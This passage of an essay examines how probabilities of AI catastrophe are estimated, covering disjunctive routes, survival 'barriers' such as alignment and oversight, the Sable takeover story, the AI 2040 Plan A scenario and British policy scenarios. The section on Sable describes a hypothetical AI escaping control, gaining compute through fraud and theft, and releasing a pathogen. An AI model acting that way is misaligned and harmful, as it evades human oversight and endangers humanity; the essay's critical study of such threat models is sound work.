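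These answers limit how much refuting one well-known story can lower the total risk. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 10% and attributes a sixth of it to the superintelligence scenario. Proving that scenario impossible would lower their total only to about 8.5%. The survey gives no support for the 10% itself, because respondents were told to assume a catastrophe and divide the probability among scenarios. Clarke and colleagues also acknowledged problems with keeping the scenarios mutually exclusive, so the shares are rough.

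### When routes share a premise

Sotala warned in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that several of his routes could occur together, as when an AI that has gradually gained power then finds a way to become much stronger. A formula that works even when routes overlap is

P(at least one route) = 1 − P(no route)

If the routes to catastrophe are independent, the chance that none of them happens is the product of the chances that each one doesn't. With ten such routes at 5% each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

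Routes to an AI catastrophe are rarely independent, because many of them need the same thing to happen first. Suppose every route requires people to build AI systems that could overpower humanity, and that this shared premise has a probability of 50%. Any catastrophe by one of these routes then includes the premise, so by the conjunction rule all the routes together can't exceed 50%. In symbols, with S for the premise,

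P(at least one route) = P(S) × P(at least one route | S)

The second factor cannot exceed 1. The table compares this with treating the routes as independent. Each route has a 20% chance if the premise is true, and so a 10% chance overall. In the middle column, the routes are independent if the premise is true.

| Number of routes | With the shared premise | Treating the routes as fully independent |
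|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 34% | 41% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 50 | Just under 50% | 99.5% |

The limit holds however many routes a writer thinks of. Likewise, Carlsmith gives his first premise a 65% probability, so all the routes that need it have a combined probability of at most 65%.

Adding a route raises the total more if the route doesn't depend on the shared premise. In the example with ten routes, adding an eleventh of the same kind raises the total from 44.6% to 45.7%. Adding an independent route that doesn't need the premise raises it to 46.8%, even if that route has only a 4% chance. A war that AI makes worse could be such a route, since it doesn't require machines that can overpower anyone. A critic can usually lower the total more by attacking the shared premise than by refuting a single route. Lowering the premise's probability from 50% to 10% cuts the total for the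 ten routes from 45% to 9%, while refuting one of the ten removes about a percentage point.

Some lists cover every route by dividing up all the possibilities. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) divide the killing of all or nearly all humans into five categories. It could be unintended, or intended by states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. They wrote stories for these categories because people who hear about the danger often ask, "But how?"

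They point out that humanity must prevent all five to survive, which is true by definition but gives no reason to think that any of the five is likely. People must also avoid large, medium and small asteroid impacts to survive, but sorting asteroids by size doesn't make an impact more likely.

### What listing does to people's estimates

In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why lists can raise probability estimates. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death due to an accident" covers the same cases as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people tend to rate the longer description as more probable. The longer description may remind them of causes they had overlooked, or bring the causes they know more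 clearly to mind. Listing the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability.

When people judge how likely or how common each of several mutually exclusive possibilities is, and the possibilities cover every case, their answers tend to add up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler found that this happens more with probabilities than with frequencies. We would expect the larger effect for AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count.

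The political psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the same problem among experts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked specialists to imagine in detail how various futures might come about, including the break-up of Canada. Such exercises are often used to open people's minds to neglected possibilities, but afterwards the experts gave too much probability to too many futures, and their totals exceeded 100%. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas than among those who relied on one big theory.

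Probability estimates for mutually exclusive futures must be wrong if they add up to more than 100%, but someone who lists only catastrophes may not notice the error. Suppose a person should give each of four mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe 5%, but picturing them raises each estimate to 10%. The total of 40% looks acceptable because it leaves room for survival. The person would see the mistake only after also picturing the safe futures one at a time. If those estimates add up to 90%, the grand total is 130%. Dividing every estimate by 1.3 would lower the total for catastrophe to 31%, which is still above the correct 20% because picturing the futures inflated the estimates for catastrophes more than those for safe futures.

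Later experiments show that lists don't always raise estimates. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that listing typical examples of an event had no effect on estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. In related work, students thought "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" was less likely than "death from a natural cause", although the two mean the same thing. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found that under some conditions people's estimates for all the possibilities add up to less than 100%.

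In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that listing an event's details often made it seem less likely, especially if people already had those details in mind. They found that extra detail makes an event harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

These results make it hard to predict how a list like Sotala's changes a reader's estimate of the danger. A plausible route that the reader had overlooked would probably raise the estimate, and rightly. An escape onto the internet is familiar from films, so mentioning it might add nothing, or even lower the estimate by making the description more complicated. An AI adviser whom nobody dares to contradict may seem so unusual that the whole danger sounds less likely. Sotala's remedy for one bias may therefore introduce another, and we don't know in which direction,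 because no experiment appears to have tested lists of AI risks in this way.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end. They ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, and identify four barriers:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
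- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one barrier is enough to prevent destruction. They call this a Swiss cheese model, because an accident happens only when the holes in several slices line up. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They calculate its probability by multiplying together the chances that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows their results for four imaginary people.

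| Chance that each barrier works, given that the earlier ones failed | Pessimist | "Alignment fan" | Moderate optimist | Strong optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Alignment | 10% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Oversight | 10% | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 66% | 21.6% | 6.25% | 0.01% |

The strong optimist thinks each barrier is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, but their estimates of the probability of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Disagreements about each barrier can lead to much larger disagreements about the overall risk.

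Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5%. They note that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to get the risk below 5%. They consider that a strong belief because each barrier faces serious problems. For example, a ban would be hard to maintain because many countries and companies want advanced AI. But some people are more confident than that. The blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave ordinary training and better safety methods a combined 91% chance of making AI systems safe. The method shows how much confidence a low estimate requires, but whether that confidence is reasonable depends on evidence about AI.

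They also hope to shift the burden of proof to people who dismiss the risk. Critics can call any story of destruction speculative, but anyone who expects humanity to survive relies on an account of how it does so, which may be just as speculative. This applies the same standard fairly to both sides. But even if nobody can describe a convincing barrier to destruction, it doesn't follow that destruction is the default outcome.

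### Missing barriers and barriers that fail together

The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that the list of barriers may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist, some of them hostile, with none able to take over because the others would stop it. Humanity would then survive even though nobody had made all the systems safe and people weren't overseeing them. An estimate that leaves out such futures overstates the risk, while one based on a list of routes to destruction understates it if any routes are missing. Dung therefore treats the estimate from barriers as an upper bound and the estimate from routes as a lower bound, and recommends making both.

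Adding a fifth barrier called "anything else" wouldn't solve the problem, he argues, because nobody can judge the probability of futures they haven't thought of. The survey by Clarke and colleagues suggests that such a category can be large. Its respondents gave "other scenarios" a higher median than any of the five named ones, and most of the scenarios they described in their comments had no public write-up.

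Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add competing AI systems as a fifth survival story and accepted that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. They doubted that the overestimate was large, and compared their list to the reasons a friend might skip a party, where illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels probably cover most of the possibilities. The comparison is weak because people know from long experience why friends skip parties, whereas nobody has experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

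Both bounds also depend on the numbers being right. If someone overestimates the chance that a ban will hold, the calculated risk may be too low, even if the list omits a barrier.

Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher, questioned whether one barrier is enough. She used Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which strike suddenly, and accumulative risks, which build up as many connected systems grow fragile. Bank failures can turn into a financial crisis without any bank planning it, and widespread use of AI might weaken society in a similar way. Even fairly limited AI could then cause a slow collapse after a technical plateau. If the moderate optimist gave such a collapse a 10% chance after a plateau, the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%.

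Cappelen and colleagues answered that a world in which limited AI leads to human extinction over hundreds of years wouldn't count as a technical plateau by their definition. That keeps the formula valid but makes a plateau less likely. Anyone who gave it a 50% chance while thinking only of superintelligence should lower that estimate.

The barriers may also fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this question for AI safety techniques, since several layers of protection help much less if they share a weakness. Suppose the moderate optimist thinks that humanity is either good at handling AI, so that each barrier has a 90% chance of working, or bad at it, so that each has a 10% chance. The two are equally likely, so each barrier considered alone has a 50% chance. But the chance that all four fail is

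0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 33%

which is more than five times the 6.25% in the table. Once the first barrier has failed, humanity is probably bad at handling AI, and the chance that the second will work drops to 18%. The method does ask for probabilities that assume the earlier failures, so the mistake would be in answering 50% each time. Marco Grossi made a related criticism in *What are the odds?* (2025), arguing that for somebody with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the structure of the barriers makes destruction more likely than it first appears.

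Other critics debated how strong particular barriers are. Rory Svarc defended alignment by pointing out that countries have conflicting goals without destroying each other. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, which might not be true of people and superintelligent AI.

### The same future as a chain or a list

The moderate optimist could describe their beliefs as a catastrophe story in which scientists overcome every obstacle, no ban holds, the machines acquire dangerous goals, and oversight fails. This story needs four things to go wrong, so it sounds like it has too many details. The optimist could also describe the same beliefs as a list of four safeguards, any one of which would save humanity. The probability of catastrophe is 6.25% either way, so the choice of description is no reason to believe or doubt that number.

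Soares's list looks similar, but in his model one failure is enough to destroy humanity, while Cappelen and colleagues think one success is enough to save it. Both can't be true of the same four items, because if alignment alone guarantees survival, oversight isn't required.

The two models fit together if Soares's requirements are parts of a single barrier. AI systems will have safe goals only if researchers find a method, have enough time to apply it, and work for an organization that can tell whether it worked. If each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones are met, alignment has a 34% chance, and the moderate optimist's risk rises from 6.25% to 8.2%. Cappelen and colleagues ask people who expect survival to make the same correction, which here applies within one of their own barriers.

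How the argument is framed matters more for people who avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes below 20% or above 80% can't put the risk of catastrophe above 0.8⁴ = 41% if they estimate the chance that each of four barriers fails. If they instead estimate the chance that humanity meets each of four requirements for survival, they can't put the risk below 59%.

There is some evidence that the form of a question affects experts in this way. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave catastrophe a lower probability when they had to give good outcomes a share of the same 100%, as support theory predicts.

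A person can check for the problem by estimating the risk both ways, as Dung suggests. Suppose the moderate optimist also considers three mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe and gives each 4%. The routes add up to 12%, but the barrier estimates imply a risk of no more than 6.25%, so at least one of the seven estimates must be wrong. Neither the conflict nor an average of the two totals shows which one, so the person has to go back to the evidence on the routes and barriers, perhaps beginning with whether a ban could last.

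## Stories told as illustrations or plans

The conjunction rule counts most heavily against a story offered as a forecast, a claim that events will go as described. AI 2027 presents its story in roughly this way, as a best guess. But a story can also be told to show how something could happen, to test a policy, or to recommend a plan. Such a story is just as improbable as a forecast with the same details, though that may not be an objection to it.

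### A takeover story that its authors don't expect

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable escapes, obtains computing power through fraud and theft, and releases a pathogen that only it can partly cure. Desperate for treatments, people give it more and more computing power, which it uses to build robots that replace human workers. It then makes itself far more intelligent and consumes the Earth.

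On the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that a few choices, each plausible alone, soon make any particular path very unlikely. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose the story because it was plausible and easy to write. They set it in the near future for ease of writing too, not because they were sure the danger would come so soon. A critic who multiplied the probabilities of the story's steps, as Marcus did with AI 2027, would get a tiny probability, which Yudkowsky and Soares already accept.

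They make a much stronger claim about the ending. They call the path a "hard call" and the ending an "easy call", explaining, "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable." Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their comparisons. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery will draw, but a person who buys one ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt.

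Because the story is only an example, its steps can be unlikely but not impossible. Someone who can't see how a computer program could kill anyone needs only one route that would work, however improbable. If a biologist showed that no pathogen could do what Sable's does, the story would fail as an example, though another story might still work.

A story's ending also may not depend on all of its details. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes made in a 40-minute video retelling. To save time, the video simplifies or cuts points such as the large set of mathematics problems that Galvanic gives Sable and the successive waves of the pandemic. The case for expecting extinction doesn't depend on either.

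Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, points out that the story relies on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from worse than people at most intellectual tasks to much better. She argues that the book's near-certainty about extinction also relies on a fast takeoff, because people would have many chances to learn from their mistakes if AI improved gradually. The book hardly defends the idea that takeoff would be fast. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, and Collier disagrees.

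If Collier is right, every route to extinction depends on a fast takeoff, so extinction can't be more probable than a fast takeoff. If Yudkowsky is right, that limit applies only to the story. Yudkowsky and Soares also sketch a beginning in which AI progresses slowly and people patch each problem as it appears, until one day the AI systems are able to win. This answers Collier's objection only if the patching wouldn't have taught people enough to make the later systems safe, and she and they disagree about that.

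### Losing to a stronger chess player

The main comparison is with chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* says that a human player couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program far better than any person, but could easily predict that it would win.

Suppose that a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of Stockfish's moves, given the game so far. The chance of guessing all the moves in a 20-move game is

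0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

but the spectator can still be more than 99% sure that Stockfish will beat an amateur. The guessed game is only one of a vast number that Stockfish would win, just as the blackout story is only one route to its outcome. The comparison adds that people can be nearly sure of an ending without being able to describe a likely route to it.

The 99% comes from Stockfish's years of beating strong players and from everybody knowing what it is trying to do, not from the imagined game. Yudkowsky stressed the second point in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, where he wrote that the outcome of a game played by the world champion Garry Kasparov was predictable "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". He also described being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. He couldn't predict a single turn, but he knew that his friend wanted him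 to catch his flight and could find the way.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasted Kasparov with a pinball machine. Somebody who knows the odds of each bounce can prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to prove that he will win without also knowing that he wants to.

Nobody knows what goals a future superintelligence would have. Yudkowsky and Soares think its goals would be strange, and that almost any strange goal would be easier to reach with humanity gone. So the comparison supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wants, but the claim that what it wants would kill everybody needs a separate argument. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to. He still opposes building one, whether the chance is 10% or 90%.

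A chess game also starts with equal pieces. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a grandmaster should reliably beat the program AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts without its queen. The estimate extends a rule of thumb for one pawn to a queen, which is worth about nine pawns, so it may be wrong about the queen, but some handicap must be large enough for the grandmaster to win. Chess can't show whether AI systems would start with a handicap or an advantage against eight billion people.

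The near-certainty in the lottery and ice cube examples also comes from elsewhere. Every set of lottery numbers is equally likely and almost all of them lose, so anyone can work out the odds. We have no comparable list of equally likely futures with AI. According to Lawfare's review, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

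Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book, not on the details of the story. Criticism of those details therefore leaves the case intact, but the story also supports the case only by showing that a route to catastrophe exists.

They suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing. That would depend on how the writers chose them, since a writer could produce a hundred stories that all end in ruin or a hundred that all end well. The collection would be evidence only if the writers picked the beginnings without regard to the endings and then asked what would most probably follow from each one.

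Easy calls can also be wrong. The book's own example, which Quirk lists, is the prediction that Vesna Vulović would die in a plane crash that she survived in 1972.

### A plan that will probably not happen

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

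Under the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems for years of research on how to make stronger ones safe. The schedule allows for cheating, since the group estimates that a country would need more than a decade to build a dangerous lead with the untraced 1.5%.

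The authors don't expect this either. They give "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Timewell, a secondary source, reports 3–15%, perhaps because that range leaves out plans that are only similar.

A forecast with a 5–20% probability is probably wrong. Someone choosing between plans, however, needs to know how things would go if people tried each one, and the 5–20% partly reflects the chance that nobody tries. A president who rejected the plan because presidents were unlikely to adopt it would be reasoning in a circle.

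Kokotajlo also puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens. Suppose that without a deal the risk is 50%, that a government that tries for a deal has a 20% chance of getting one that lasts, and that a failed attempt leaves the risk where it was. The risk after trying is

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 50% = 43%

so trying is worth seven percentage points, even though it fails four times out of five.

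The low chance of success becomes a good objection if failure would make matters worse, and Kokotajlo explains how it could. Chips would keep accumulating during the deal, so if it broke down, countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore requires them to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it collapses. A critic can reasonably doubt that governments about to race each other would do this. The table shows how far a failed attempt could raise the risk above 50% before trying did more harm than good.

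| Chance that a deal lasts, if a government tries | Risk after a failed attempt at which trying stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | 52% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 85% |

If the deal had only a 5% chance of success, a failure that added two percentage points to the risk would be enough to make the attempt a mistake. The critic needs to know both the chance of success and how much failure would add to the risk, and multiplying the probabilities of the plan's steps gives only the chance of success.

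A plan's low chance of adoption is also a good objection to spending time campaigning for it. Suppose a campaign could raise the chance of Plan A from 10% to 11%, and Plan A would cut the risk by 35 points. The campaign would then reduce the expected risk by 0.35 points. If it could instead raise the chance of a chip-tracking law from 40% to 50%, and that law would cut the risk by 5 points, the expected reduction would be 0.5 points. Kokotajlo recommends working on such smaller measures too, including chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful even if no treaty follows.

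Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave believably and try to thwart America when it suits them. America's good choices were never meant to be likely, so the story is best read as a claim about what would happen if America chose well. Given that assumption, the conjunction rule still applies to the remaining steps, so China's agreement and a decade of working inspections must together be likely enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

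Some readers doubted the assumption. Semafor wrote that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement thought that politicians in 2028 might not connect AI with China at all, and that a government alarmed by AI companies might take them over. These objections concern whether the plan could start, but the possibility of a takeover also matters to a government that is already willing, because it is a rival plan.

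Alexander recalls Kokotajlo calling Plan A a floor, meaning people should ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome at least as good. That comparison is fair only if it assumes the same leaders for both plans. Racing ahead might also end well in a story where America made only good choices, and Plan A might end badly under typical leaders.

### Scenarios for testing policies

The British government tells stories about AI for another purpose. Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, sets out five futures so that departments can check how their policies would fare in each:

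- **Slow Burn.** Progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected.
- **Open Frontier.** Progress slows, but AI is widely available and security measures fail to contain many harms.
- **Augmented Growth.** Progress continues, workers adapt and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy.** Progress continues, and many people lose their jobs while most of the profits go abroad.
- **Take-Off.** AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work, and systems with the wrong aims pose severe risks.

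The Government Office for Science states that its AI futures are not predictions and that estimating their likelihood was outside its scope. Each future combines settings for six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. With five possible settings for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so any one of them is very improbable.

A story can be improbable and still be useful as a test. A fire drill may assume a fire in the kitchen at noon, but it teaches people how to leave the building in any fire. Likewise, a policy that copes with Take-Off may cope with many similar futures. The improbable details matter only when a policy works because of them, like an escape route that is safe only when the fire is in the kitchen.

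The set also doesn't show how likely a bad future is. For the first edition, the office combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures, discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and had experts vote for the five that were most diverse and informative. One scenario in the new set includes a takeoff with severely dangerous systems, but that doesn't make its probability one in five. Readers also can't add the scenarios' probabilities together, because the office says the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive.

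The think tank CFG openly made a similar choice in its own set of futures. It left out those in which powerful, freely downloadable AI models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers.

Probabilities matter again when a department has to decide whether to pay for something. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent a loss of £5 billion. On money alone, it is worth buying only if the loss has at least a 2% chance of happening without it. The Government Office for Science is right that calculation can't remove this kind of uncertainty, but a department that buys the safeguard is acting as if the chance were 2% or more. That threshold applies to the total chance of the loss, by any route, so an official who rejects the safeguard because Take-Off as written has less than a 2% chance is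 mistaking the chance of one story for the chance of the loss.

### Whether readers heed the label

These writers all tell readers not to take the story as a forecast, but psychology experiments suggest that this instruction is hard to follow. In the closest experiment, reported in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues gave people a real patient's case history and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. Some people knew from the beginning that the event was hypothetical. After explaining it, they still rated it as more likely than people who hadn't explained it.

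John Carroll found a similar effect without asking people for explanations, in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who had imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who had imagined Ford winning. Carroll's explanation was that events seem more likely when they come to mind easily.

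Learning about a new cause can justify a higher estimate, but that hardly applies here, because people learned nothing new about the voters by picturing Carter's victory. The experiment also concerned the outcome, not a detailed route to it. If the effect carries over to AI, someone who pictures Sable's takeover might think extinction by any route is more likely, even while agreeing that Sable's story will never happen.

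Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people find the danger "a lot more real" after vividly imagining one path to ruin. Carroll's result suggests that this feeling may also lead them to judge the danger more probable. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario because a faster one would have felt less plausible. They call the scenario they chose "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

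How easily people can imagine an event seems to affect how likely they think it is. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), asked students to imagine catching an illness. Doing so made the illness seem more likely when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, and less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A realistic story of the future, full of strange and unexplained events, might therefore lower a reader's probability estimate because the events are hard to picture, regardless of the evidence.

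Calling a story fiction may not make it much less persuasive. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read about a child's murder in a shopping mall. Readers who became more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to those it implied, and labelling it fact or fiction made little difference. But some of those readers may have been absorbed because they already held such beliefs.

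Catastrophe fiction can also have the opposite effect. Thomas Lowe and colleagues, in *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), surveyed British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. The viewers came out more worried about climate change, but they thought extreme events caused by it were less likely than they had before. The film may have made such events seem fictional.

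Quirk has a similar worry about the book, that readers who object to details of its Sable story might think they have refuted the whole thesis. He found the story neither interesting nor compelling. The blogger who split the risk into five stages thought the book vivid and mostly well written, but disliked how often it offered parables in place of arguments. The reader who questioned the politics of Plan A liked the detail, having long wanted somebody to spell out the chain of events behind predictions about AI. None of these reactions shows whether anyone's estimate changed, and nobody appears to have given people the same AI story under different labels and compared their answers.

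For now, asking readers to consider another ending looks more promising than a disclaimer. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who explained one outcome and then a different one favoured the first less strongly. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect propose this exercise when they encourage unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. They add that such stories tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise may do little for readers who agree, because Hirt and Markman's method worked only when people found the alternative plausible.
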